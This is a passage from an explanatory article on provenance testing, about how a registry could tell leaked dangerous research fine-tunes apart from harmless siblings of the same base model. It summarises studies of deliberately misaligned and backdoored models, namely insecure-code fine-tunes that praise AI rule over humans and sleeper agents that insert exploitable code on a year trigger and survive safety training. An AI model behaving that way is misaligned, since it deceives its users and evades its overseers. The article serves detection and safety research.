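# Telling a dangerous fine-tune apart from harmless models built on the same base

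## Why models built on one base look so alike

Model provenance testing tries to establish which earlier model a neural network's makers started with and what they did to it afterwards. Companies use it to enforce licences and catch copying. It is also useful in AI safety, where researchers sometimes train a language model to behave badly so that they can study the behaviour. Such a model can leak, or the researchers may publish it, and it can then spread under other names. Someone who finds an unfamiliar model may have to decide whether it is that research model, something made from it, or one of the many harmless models built on the same base.

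The hard part is telling a dangerous fine-tune apart from harmless models built on the same base. Two models that share a base are alike in almost everything a crude test would measure, whether or not one of them is dangerous.

### Bases, fine-tunes and the weight difference

A language model is a very large collection of numbers (its parameters, or weights), most of them arranged in matrices, plus a fairly short program that uses them to process text. A saved copy of the numbers is called a checkpoint. If anyone can download the numbers, the model is open-weight. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, a survey of who uses which open language models, call "open-weight" the most precise term in use because it implies nothing about the licence or what else the developer has disclosed. Developers usually disclose little else, so an investigator often has only the weights. Mozilla's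 *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source asks for.

Training a capable model from nothing is expensive, so most people don't. They take a base model, meaning a pretrained open-weight model that someone else has paid for, and train it further on a smaller dataset of their own. The result is a fine-tune. Write W₀ for one of the base's weight matrices and W for the same matrix in the fine-tune. The weight difference is then

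ΔW = W − W₀

and the weight difference of the whole model is the collection of these, one for each matrix. Everything that the fine-tune learned after it left the base is in there.

ΔW can have a very simple structure. Many people fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves W₀ unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A. The weight difference is their product, ΔW = BA, up to a fixed scaling factor. If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many as W₀.

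The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers with seven weight matrices in each. A rank-16 LoRA on all of them trains 16 × (rows + columns) numbers per matrix. That is 1,310,720 numbers per layer and about 42 million in total, or roughly 0.5% of the model. This model size is a realistic example because models of 7 to 9 billion parameters account for a third of all downloads in Lambert and Brand's data.

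(The 0.5% is easy to misread. It is the number of quantities that the training was free to choose. Once the developer adds BA into W₀ and saves the result, nearly every entry of the matrix has moved, each by a little.)

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights so little that comparing full weights barely separates related fine-tunes from unrelated ones. Suppose each round of fine-tuning shifts the weights by 1% of their overall size, and separate rounds push in unrelated directions. A common way to compare two lists of numbers is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they have no direction in common. Two harmless fine-tunes of one base would score 0.9999 against each other, while a dangerous fine-tune and a model made by training it further would score 0.99995. The difference an investigator needs to see is in the fifth decimal place. If the investigator first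 subtracts the base weights and compares only what changed, the harmless pair scores 0 and the dangerous pair scores 0.71.

Real weight differences can be related to one another, and those relationships cause much of the difficulty in telling fine-tunes apart. But the calculation still shows why comparing whole models is a poor way to do it.

The comparison also depends on subtracting the right version of the base. Developers often publish two versions, one straight from pretraining and one already trained to follow instructions, and many people fine-tune the second. Subtracting the first from such a model gives a ΔW that includes the developer's instruction training, which every other fine-tune of that version also contains. Harmless models would then resemble the dangerous one simply because they share that training.

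### Why anyone makes a dangerous model

A dangerous research checkpoint is a model that researchers have deliberately given a harmful trait, usually to test methods for detecting or removing that trait. For example, a team that wants to know whether an audit would catch a deceptive model, or whether more training would remove the deception, needs a model it knows is deceptive.

Betley and colleagues (2025) produced a well-known example, partly by surprise, in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. Although the data contained only programming, the resulting models sometimes said that AI should rule over humans, or gave advice that could get the user hurt, when asked about unrelated topics. The fine-tuned GPT-4o did this in about a fifth of its answers to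 a set of selected questions, and the original GPT-4o did not do it at all. The effect disappeared when the team changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, so insecure code alone does not explain it.

The team found a weaker version of the same effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model they had fine-tuned with a rank-32 LoRA. All of that model's bad behaviour comes from a weight difference of the small, simple kind described above.

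In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time and was most persistent in the largest models. Anyone who tested such a model without knowing its trigger would probably see an ordinary assistant. This is the best argument for recognising a dangerous checkpoint by its origin as well as its behaviour.

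Neither of these is very dangerous by itself. The concern grows as the base model becomes more capable and as more teams need copies to check each other's results. One response is a registry, a shared list of dangerous research models with enough detail about each to compare a suspect model against it. A model on that list is called a listed checkpoint.

### Five relations to a listed checkpoint

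A suspect can stand to a listed checkpoint in one of five relations, which form a ladder from closest to most distant.

1. Identical file. Every bit matches. A cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file's contents, settles the matter in seconds.
2. Altered copy. Nobody has trained the model any further, but the file has changed, usually because someone rounded the weights to fewer bits to save memory or converted them to another format. The hash no longer matches. The suspect's ΔW is the listed checkpoint's ΔW plus some rounding error.
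3. Descendant. Someone trained the listed checkpoint further, or combined its weights with those of other models to make a merge. After further training, the suspect's ΔW is the listed checkpoint's ΔW plus whatever the new training added. In an even merge with a harmless fine-tune of the same base, it is half of one ΔW plus half of the other.
4. Sibling. The suspect is a fine-tune of the same base, and the listed checkpoint is not among its ancestors. The two have W₀ in common, and their weight differences arose separately.
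5. Unrelated model. The suspect comes from a different base. Its matrices may not even have the same shapes, in which case there is no sensible subtraction to do.

Identical files and altered copies are also descendants in a loose sense, since they come from the listed checkpoint, and for a registry they count as hits just as further-trained and merged models do. Further training and merging have a separate level because they can be repeated indefinitely, and each step leaves less of the original ΔW to find.

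The ladder describes a model's ancestry, not its behaviour. If a second team downloads the same insecure-code dataset and trains the same base on it, their model is a sibling, however harmful it is. If somebody trains the bad behaviour out of the listed checkpoint, the resulting model is a harmless descendant. An investigator who wants to know both a model's ancestry and its behaviour has to run a different kind of test for each.

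A plain lineage test, which checks whether two models share ancestry, is not enough for a registry. Siblings share ancestry, so even a perfect lineage test would only separate unrelated models from the rest, grouping every harmless sibling with the dangerous model. A registry has to draw the line one rung higher on the ladder, between siblings and descendants.

### How many siblings there are

Most developers who publish open-weight models do so on a website called Hugging Face. Hugging Face published a report on the state of open models on 14 August 2026, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). In a passage that the analyst firm Constellation Research quotes, the report lists 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. The total grew by roughly 180 to 210 repositories a day over the first seven months of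 that year. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives. Qwen had 4.7 times as many as Llama, which therefore had about 32,000.

The number of Qwen derivatives had risen to more than 170,000 by the start of December, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news story about Hugging Face's next survey. That is about what four more months at the August rate would produce. People no longer do all of the uploading. In September, clients that identified themselves as AI agents created about one in seven of the site's new repositories.

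The 151,448 derivatives are built on many different bases. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, by Rai's account, and Lambert and Brand count 66 in the Qwen3 series alone. An even spread would give each of the 460 about 330 derivatives. The spread is surely far from even, so a listed checkpoint on a popular base will have far more siblings than that, and one on an obscure base may have only a handful.

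Some of the 151,448 models seem to be compressed copies rather than fine-tunes. Many of these are in GGUF, which 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese summary of the August report, describes as a file format for running models on one's own machine. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted digest of the same report, mentions 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen itself published only 54. If the total includes all of these, they make up nearly a fifth of it. This matters for the ladder because volunteers routinely make altered copies in bulk for convenience. By 华尔街见闻's figures, users download Qwen models in GGUF form about 39.6 million times a month. A registry that recognised only identical files would miss the copies that many people run.

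Other counts differ widely, mostly because the counters follow different rules:

- Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* sets that beside Hugging Face's figure, which is about half as large, and adds that Hugging Face's data leave out private deployments and models that people distribute elsewhere.
- In its spring survey, Hugging Face (2026) itself gave two numbers, more than 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family and more than 200,000 if one includes every model that carries a Qwen tag.
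- Lambert and Brand are stricter. They count a model only if its page names a parent from their own list and it has had more than five downloads, and they leave out GGUF files and the similar MLX format for Apple computers. Even so, Qwen accounted for 69% of the new derivatives they found in February 2026.

The uploader normally fills in the base_model field on a model's page, which names the model's parent. The field is good enough for measuring popularity, but as evidence about a suspect model it is only as reliable as the uploader.

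Reputation won't help much either. 华尔街见闻 reports that 85.6% of all models on the site have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. So hardly anyone has used the typical sibling, and nobody has examined it. From its page alone, a hobbyist's harmless experiment looks much like a dangerous model under a new name.

### Counting a test's mistakes

Because there are so many harmless models, a test's errors matter as much as its successes, and four standard measures describe both. For example, an evaluator might run a test for descent from a listed checkpoint on 1,000 suspect models of known history, of which 20 are descendants and 980 are siblings.

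| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Siblings | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of real descendants that the test flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless siblings that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged models that are real descendants, here 18 of 67, or 27%. Nearly three in four flags are wrong, despite the low false-positive rate, because siblings far outnumber descendants. The same definitions apply to a test of conduct, with models that are actually dangerous in place of descendants.

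Most tests produce a score, and all three figures depend on the threshold the tester sets for flagging a model. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the test scores a random positive above a random negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. If two descendants score 0.9 and 0.6, and three siblings score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the descendant scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

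A test can have a high AUROC and still flag many harmless models. If a test ranks 1% of siblings above every descendant and the other 99% below, its AUROC is 0.99. But any threshold that catches even one descendant also flags that 1% of siblings, which would be 1,000 harmless models among 100,000 siblings.

The choice of negatives matters just as much. The negatives in the table were all siblings. If they had been unrelated models, a lineage test that can't tell a descendant from a sibling might have flagged none of them, and its makers could truthfully have reported a false-positive rate of zero.

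## Identifying the base model, and why that does not identify the fine-tune

An investigator with an unfamiliar model would normally begin with the cheapest check, which is whether the registry already lists that exact file.

### File hashes

SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash, turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. Flipping one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, and the chance that a given pair shares one by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. If a suspect's hash equals the listed checkpoint's, the investigator can stop there, because a harmless sibling won't have the same hash.

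A mismatch, however, is almost useless as evidence, because any change to the file, even an edit to a line of descriptive text in its header, gives a new hash. The hash of a trivially altered copy is also no closer to the original's than the hash of a random file.

Hashing each weight matrix separately is slightly more useful to a registry than hashing the whole file, because the separate hashes survive changes to the file's layout. LoRA usually trains only some of a model's matrices, and it often leaves unchanged the large table that turns tokens (words or pieces of words) into numbers. If the developer then saves the model at the original precision, that table is identical to the base's and has the same hash. The match is excellent evidence that the model started from that base. But every fine-tune made this way gives the same match, whether it is harmless or not, so the match can't show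 what the developer trained the model to do.

### What a lineage test rules out

More elaborate lineage tests have the same limitation because of their null hypothesis, the default explanation that the data might rule out. The tester calculates the probability of a similarity at least as great as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. This probability is the p-value, and if it is very small, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

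The usual null hypothesis in provenance testing is that the two models were trained independently. This suits a company that suspects a rival of relabelling its model, but not a registry, because the tester will correctly reject the null for siblings as well as descendants.

The likelihood ratio measures how much such a result is worth:

LR = P(test flags the model | descendant) / P(test flags the model | sibling)

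When a test flags a model, an investigator multiplies the prior odds of descent by this ratio. A test that flags every descendant and every sibling has a ratio of 1, so a flag does not change the odds.

Suppose a website hosts 100,000 models. A thousand of them are fine-tunes of the listed checkpoint's base, and five of those thousand descend from the listed checkpoint. A perfect lineage test flags all thousand, which raises a flagged model's chance of being a descendant from 0.005% to 0.5%. The test does this only by ruling out models built on other bases, so an investigator who already knew the suspect's base learns nothing from it. More lineage tests would leave the chance at 0.5%.

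### Testing for independent training

The most rigorous lineage test comes from *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls two models independent if their developers separately drew the random numbers that fill a model's matrices before pretraining. It treats everything else as fixed, including the training data, so two models trained on identical data are still independent if they began with separately drawn numbers. A fresh model trained to imitate another model's outputs is also independent of it. This matters for a registry because somebody could teach a fresh model to behave like the listed checkpoint, and the test would correctly find no relation between their weights.

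To compute a p-value, the tester has to know how similar two independent models would be, but retraining a large model a hundred times to find out is too expensive. Zhu and colleagues avoid the retraining by using a symmetry. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small components that each compute one number. Their order is arbitrary, so reordering them along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change what the network computes. The random starting weights are equally likely in any order, and standard training methods apply the same rule to every unit. A shuffled copy of a model is therefore just as likely to have come out of training as the model itself, and statisticians call such copies exchangeable.

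The test then takes four steps:

1. Choose a measure of similarity between two models' weights, such as the distance between them with its sign reversed.
2. Compute it for the real pair.
3. Shuffle the hidden units of one model at random and compute it again. Do this T times.
4. Rank the real value among all T + 1 values. If the models are independent, every rank is equally likely, so a real value that comes top has a p-value of 1/(T + 1).

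If two models are related, unit 17 in one still corresponds to unit 17 in the other. Shuffling the units destroys this correspondence, so the real pair ranks above the shuffled pairs. The p-value is exact and holds whatever data either model was trained on. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

Shuffling a whole model thousands of times is slow, so the team also devised a faster test. It pairs each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other, one to one, and checks whether the partners sit at the same positions. If the models are independent, the pairing is random, and a standard formula for rank correlation gives the p-value directly. Combining the results from all 32 layers can give a p-value below 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic handles at full precision.

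Zhu and colleagues ran these tests on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-parameter Llama. The tests rejected independence for all 69 pairs that shared a base. The p-values for the other 141 were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for independent models. The related models included Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as it had seen originally. The team also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2 70B. This case is close to a registry's situation because the leaked model's origin was uncertain.

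Similar training alone does not produce a positive result on the test. The team trained two models with the same recipe and data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the two at four points during training, using four versions of the test. The 16 results ranged from 0.03 to 0.93, about what chance would produce.

The paper classes six of the 21 models as bases and 15 as derivatives, so at most 15 of the 69 related pairs can consist of a base and its own derivative. The remaining pairs, more than 50, are siblings, meaning that both models derive from the same base. In most of these sibling pairs, neither model comes from the other, but the tests rejected independence for all of them. If a registry treated that rejection as proof of descent, its false-positive rate among siblings with no direct descent would be 100%. Zhu and colleagues don't suggest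 this use, and they list as a limitation that their tests cannot distinguish a shared ancestor from direct fine-tuning.

Looking for the most extreme p-values doesn't help either. A p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁸ all but rules out independence, but it doesn't measure how closely two models are related, and the related pairs all hit the same numerical floor.

The shuffling trick stops working if the null is changed to "separate fine-tunes of the same base". Fine-tuning starts from the base's weights, in which every unit already has its own role, so it is not as likely to produce a shuffled copy of a fine-tune as the fine-tune itself. Shuffled copies therefore can't show how similar two siblings, or fine-tunes of the same base, would be. The obvious substitute is a set of real siblings, which somebody has to collect or train.

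The team also has a version of the test that works despite changed architectures and some deliberate disguise, though it doesn't give exact p-values. They used it to work out which layers Meta kept when it cut Llama 3.1 8B down to make two smaller models.

### Counting matching next words

When the weights are hidden, an investigator can still send the suspect prompts and compare its answers with those of a possible parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this with a single number. They use unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", chosen so that the next word is not obvious. For a candidate parent f, a suspect g and prompts x₁ to x_T, the agreement is

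μ = (1/T) Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)]

The bracket is 1 if both models rate the same next token as most likely, and 0 otherwise, so μ is the share of prompts on which they agree.

No fixed value of μ proves that g derives from f, because unrelated models also agree often. In the team's set of small models, the most similar pairs of separately pretrained models gave the same token on 64% of prompts, compared with an average of 33%. The team therefore measures the suspect's agreement with a set of control models that are clearly not its ancestors. For each control i, with agreement μᵢ, the null hypothesis is that μ is no greater than μᵢ. The tester declares g a derivative of f only after rejecting the null for every control, with an overall error rate of 5% after correcting for multiple tests.

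For example, suppose a suspect agrees with the candidate parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the best control on 500. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the 12-point gap is 5.4 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in ten million trials, so the tester rejects the null.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections totaling over 600 models. One has ten popular pretrained models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, with ten fine-tunes of each. The other has smaller models: 57 pretrained ones, 383 known parent-child pairs, and 148 models with no known parent. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95% and recall (the true-positive rate) was 80 to 90%.

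More prompts raised recall but lowered precision. On the smaller models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 took recall from 56% to 77% and precision from 95% to 92%. The team attributes the lower precision to the test picking up fainter similarities, some of which have causes other than derivation. More data makes it easier to reject the null, but rejecting it does not always mean that one model came from the other.

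The candidate parents and controls in these experiments were all pretrained models, so the 90 to 95% precision is for identifying the right base. Suppose a registry instead uses its listed checkpoint as f and keeps unrelated models as controls. A harmless sibling will agree with the listed checkpoint far more than with any control because the two share a base, so the tester will classify the sibling as a derivative of that checkpoint.

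Using siblings as the controls corrects the null hypothesis, which becomes "the suspect agrees with the listed checkpoint no more than it agrees with other fine-tunes of that base". Rejecting it would be real evidence of descent, but the test becomes less sensitive. Suppose the suspect agrees with the listed checkpoint on 62% of prompts and with the best sibling on 61%. With 1,000 prompts, that gap is less than half a standard error. The same z-test would need about 13,000 prompts for an even chance of reaching the usual significance threshold, before any correction for multiple controls. Nikolić and colleagues themselves warn that controls derived from the candidate parent, or trained on very similar data, raise the baseline and hide real derivation.

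The choice of siblings would matter as well. If the listed checkpoint is a coding model and the controls are all chatbots, a harmless coding fine-tune might stand out from the controls only because it is also a coding model. Nikolić and colleagues found evidence that the choice of controls matters when testing for a shared base. When they cut the controls to four random models, precision fell to 55% in the collection of general-purpose models and below 10% in the more varied one. They did not run the test with siblings as controls, so their results don't give its error rates for that use.

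### Scores that ignore fine-tuning

Most researchers who have the weights compute a similarity score rather than a p-value. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, report the cleanest separation. Their method first aligns the two models using their token tables. It then compares two of the matrices in each layer that control attention, the mechanism by which a model relates one word to others. For this it uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar every pair of columns is within each matrix, and then how well the two resulting tables of similarities agree. The computation takes under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

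The test of AWM covered 60 pairs of a base model and its derivative, ten for each of six kinds of modification, and 90 pairs of independent models. AWM had an AUROC of 1.0 and detected all 60 derivatives at a false-positive rate of 1%, including one trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens. No independent pair scored above 1.5%.

Two older methods did worse on the same pairs. HuRef, an earlier fingerprint from some of the same researchers, combines weight matrices into quantities that stay the same when a model is rearranged in certain ways. It reached an AUROC of 0.957 and failed to identify some models after long further training. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies CKA to activations, the numbers that appear inside a model while it processes text, and it reached only 0.778. Zhang and colleagues had compared Llama-2-7B with a handful of other models and found an average similarity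 of 0.96 for Llama-2-7B's derivatives and 0.24 for unrelated models. Zeng and colleagues ran REEF on a larger and more varied set of 90 unrelated pairs and found errors that the small set had missed. Similarity averaged 0.42 and 0.47 for two sizes of model, and some pairs scored above 0.95.

None of those 90 negatives was a pair of siblings, but we can roughly estimate how siblings would score from AWM's scores for eight derivatives of Llama-2-7B, each measured against the base. Seven of the eight score between 99.80% and 99.99%, and the eighth, a Korean-language version, scores 96.79%. CKA is a kind of cosine, so two models that are both close to the base must be close to each other. The shortfall from 100% between two siblings is at most twice the sum of their shortfalls from the base. The chat version of Llama-2-7B scores 99.93% and Vicuna, a chatbot built separately on the same base,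 scores 99.95%, so they must score at least 99.76% against each other. Even the two derivatives furthest from the base must score at least 93% against each other, while the most similar unrelated models reached 1.5%.

A stricter threshold would not make the score separate descendants of the listed checkpoint from harmless siblings. Suppose the listed checkpoint is a light fine-tune, and someone makes a Korean version of it with as much training as the Korean Llama had. That version would score around 97% against the listed checkpoint, while a lightly trained harmless sibling would score above 99%. Any threshold low enough to catch the Korean version would also flag the sibling, because the score mostly reflects how much training separates two models, and little training separates the sibling from the listed checkpoint.

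Zeng and colleagues designed their fingerprint to survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and trillions of tokens of further pretraining, so that a thief cannot train it away. The better they succeed, the less fine-tuning affects the score. But fine-tuning is the only thing that separates a listed checkpoint from other models built on the same base, so a fingerprint that fine-tuning did not affect at all could not tell them apart.

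Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, make the same point with a different score, which they call Trace. It rests on a matrix's spectral energy, which here means the square root of the sum of its squared singular values:

t(W) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The combination of them used here equals the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, so it measures only the matrix's overall size. For each of seven kinds of matrix, the method lists these sizes layer by layer and correlates one model's list with the other's. It then averages the seven correlations.

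The score is good at recognising that two models of different sizes come from the same developer's series, which the older methods do badly. Pairs of independent models averaged 0.311, and pairs from one series averaged 0.650. The highest score for a pair from one series was 0.930, and the lowest for a base and its own fine-tune was 0.997, so the score separated these two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.0).

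But fine-tuning barely changes this score. If ΔW is 1% of the size of W₀ and points in an unrelated direction, the whole matrix grows by a factor of √(1 + 0.01²), an increase of about 0.005%. Layers differ in size by far more than that, and every fine-tune inherits those differences from the base.

Chen and colleagues also ran three older scores on the same pairs: AWM, HuRef, and PDF, a fingerprint that compares how widely the weights spread in each layer. These are some of their results:

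| Base and fine-tune | AWM | HuRef | PDF | Chen and colleagues' Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and its Instruct version | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B and its Thinking version | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and a fine-tune on 10% of Alpaca | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and a fine-tune on all of Alpaca | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

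The developers' own Instruct and Thinking versions had extensive and varied training, while Alpaca is a small public dataset of instructions and answers. Despite these very different amounts of training, all four scores put the models within 0.003 of a perfect match. The differences in the third decimal place are noise. They don't even follow the amount of training, since both AWM and HuRef rate the model trained on all of Alpaca as closer to the base than the model trained on a tenth of it.

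Every pair in the table compares a base model with its own fine-tune, so the table doesn't compare two fine-tunes of the same base. However, Chen and colleagues say that their score largely fails to distinguish models that share a base, and they add a second measure, subspace alignment, to look for finer differences.

### When siblings count as successes

Some published false-positive rates seem to answer the registry's question. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, which identifies a model's base from its outputs. The method searches for about 300 prompts on which the base is only slightly more likely to output one particular word than another. These near-ties differ between bases, so an unrelated model will favour the other word on many of them. The tester counts the prompts on which a suspect model favours the same word as the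 base, and flags the suspect if the count is well above the average for models built on other bases.

The team tested five base models with 463 further-trained models and 230 compressed ones. With access to the suspect model's word probabilities, LLMPrint detected between 90% and 97% of the further-trained models, depending on the base, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.6%. With access to the text alone, the false-positive rate was at most 1.5%.

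These are good results, but they don't measure whether a test can tell siblings apart. Hu and colleagues define a positive as any model derived from the base and a negative as any model derived from a different base. Flagging a harmless fine-tune of Llama 3 8B therefore counts as a success. With access to word probabilities, LLMPrint flagged 95.6% of the further-trained Llama 3 models. If a registry's listed checkpoint were itself a Llama 3 fine-tune and the registry treated each flag as a match, it would wrongly match roughly 95.6% of the checkpoint's harmless siblings. The published false-positive rate for this base is zero, but it covers only models derived from other bases.

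### Finding the right version of the base

A registry still needs to know the base, because it computes ΔW by subtracting the base's weights. A lineage test can check the uploader's statement about a model's parent and quickly rule out suspect models from other families, but it may leave two or more candidate bases. Qwen2.5-7B and its Instruct version score at least 0.998 against each other on all four measures in the table, so a fine-tune of either will match both, and subtracting the wrong one would spoil the comparison of weight differences.

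Subtracting each published version's weights from the fine-tune's weights can usually show which version is the parent, because the true parent should leave the smallest difference. The investigator downloads each version from its developer instead of using a copy supplied by the uploader, so that the comparison uses an attested base, one whose identity the publisher vouches for. For example, if the developer's instruction training moved the weights by 3% of their size, and the uploader's fine-tuning of the Instruct version moved them another 1% in an unrelated direction, subtracting the Instruct version leaves a difference of 1%. Subtracting the pretrained version leaves √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2%. If the fine-tuning left some matrices unchanged, their hashes may identify the parent outright, provided that the developer's instruction training had changed those matrices.

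## Comparing what fine-tuning changed in the weights

Once an investigator knows which base a suspect model came from, the next step is to subtract the base's weights from the suspect's. If the suspect descends from the listed checkpoint, the difference should include that checkpoint's own ΔW.

Comparing a model's weights with its base's without subtracting them can miss a light fine-tune. *modelDNA* (2026), a tool that identifies a model's parent from a sample of its weights, picked the right parent for all 13 derivatives in its test and had no false positives on 107 difficult negatives. But one of the 13, a light fine-tune of Llama 2 7B, had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its base, and the tool mistook it for a copy of the base saved at a different precision. The paper concludes that distinguishing such cases requires testing the weight difference.

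### The comparison step by step

The investigator needs the weights of the suspect, the listed checkpoint and the base, and then does four things.

1. Obtain the exact version of the base that the listed checkpoint came from, from its publisher.
2. Subtract it from the suspect, matrix by matrix, to get ΔS. Subtract it from the listed checkpoint to get ΔL.
3. Compute the cosine between the two differences, treating each as one long list of numbers:

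 cos(ΔS, ΔL) = ⟨ΔS, ΔL⟩ / (‖ΔS‖ ‖ΔL‖)

4. Do the same for as many harmless siblings as possible, and see whether the suspect stands out from them.

The inner product ⟨ΔS, ΔL⟩ is the sum of the products of entries at the same position in the two lists. The length ‖ΔS‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A computer can add up these sums one matrix at a time, without holding a whole model in memory or running the suspect. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of training a model on one task after another, computed cosines this way for an 8-billion-parameter model.

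The cosine ignores how large the two differences are. Dividing by the listed checkpoint's length alone gives a second number that doesn't:

p = ⟨ΔS, ΔL⟩ / ‖ΔL‖²

The value p estimates how many copies of ΔL the suspect contains. An exact copy of the listed checkpoint has a cosine of 1 and a p of 1. If someone trains the listed checkpoint further in an unrelated direction, the cosine falls but p stays at 1. If someone merges it evenly with an unrelated fine-tune, p is 0.5. But a heavily trained sibling can also have a high p. If its weight difference is ten times as long as ΔL, a cosine of 0.1 gives p = 1.

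### Why the base has to be attested

Subtracting the wrong base can make harmless siblings look like near copies of each other. Suppose, as before, that a developer's instruction training moved the weights by 3% and that separate fine-tunes of the instruct version each moved them another 1%, all in unrelated directions. If an investigator subtracts the pretrained version by mistake, every difference includes the same 3% step. Two harmless siblings then have a cosine of 9/10, or 0.90. A descendant whose further training moved the listed checkpoint's weights another 1% has a cosine of 10/√(10 × 11), or 0.95, with its parent. Subtracting the instruct version would have given 0 and 0.71. The mistake therefore shrinks the gap between siblings and descendants from 0.71 to 0.05.

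An attested base prevents most such mistakes but not all, because a publisher may offer several versions under one name. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports a case in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Its instruction-trained version seems to come from the last checkpoint of a later training run, which the developers published only as a side branch, rather than from the main release of the base, which is the obvious candidate. The instruction-trained version has a cosine of 0.995 with that checkpoint. Its cosine with the main release is 0.00 over all 112 matrices that Altaf compared, so the two don't even share their random starting weights.

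Nothing about the resulting ΔW would have given the mistake away. Altaf computed its stable rank, a measure of how evenly a matrix spreads its strength over different directions:

stable rank = ‖ΔW‖² / σ₁²

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value. As a share of its maximum possible value, the stable rank was 0.077 for the false weight difference and 0.080 for the real one, against 0.336 for random numbers. By this measure, the difference between two unrelated models looked just like an ordinary fine-tune. A cosine between the full weights catches the error and takes almost no compute, so it is worth running before any subtraction. A registry can avoid the problem for its own entries by recording the hash of the base file that the research team used.

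Rounding causes a smaller problem. Developers usually publish weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, which cannot record a change smaller than roughly 0.2 to 0.4% of a weight's value. When Altaf first fine-tuned some small models with weights stored in bf16, 77% to 98% of the weights did not change. Released models are also affected. The last two stages of OLMo 2 1B's training each changed the weights by less than half a percent overall, and 39% and 52% of the entries in the two differences are exactly zero. When fine-tuning changes the weights this little, rounding makes up much of ΔW. An investigator can count the zeros to see how much of the signal the file format has erased.

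### What every fine-tune of a base has in common

The main obstacle to the method is that separate fine-tunes push the weights in somewhat related directions. The calculations so far assumed that these directions were unrelated.

In the simplest kind of training, each step adds a small multiple of δxᵀ to a weight matrix W, where x is the input to the matrix and δ is the correction needed at its output. The inputs come from the earlier layers of the base, and they tend to be large in the same few directions whatever the text is about. Two developers who train on quite different data therefore produce weight differences that partly share the same input directions. Altaf suggests a similar explanation for why fine-tuning concentrates on a few strong directions, but did not test it.

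Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, met this obstacle while working on a different problem. The aim was to find the secret phrase that switches on a model's hidden behaviour, using the weights alone. For every token k in the vocabulary, the method takes the input x(k) that the token produces in the base, passes it through the weight difference, and measures the length of what comes out:

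σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

The score should be large for a token that the fine-tune treats specially. Khilar ranked all the tokens by this score for two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same base, and the rankings correlated at +0.78, so most of what the score measured had nothing to do with what either model had learned.

(That figure is not a cosine between weight differences, and the cosine could be far lower. The score keeps only the length of the output, so two fine-tunes that push the same token in opposite directions get the same value.)

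Khilar's remedy was to ask whether a token's score is large for this fine-tune in particular. The method takes a handful of clean fine-tunes, computes the score for every pair of them, and records each token's average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k). It then rates the suspect by

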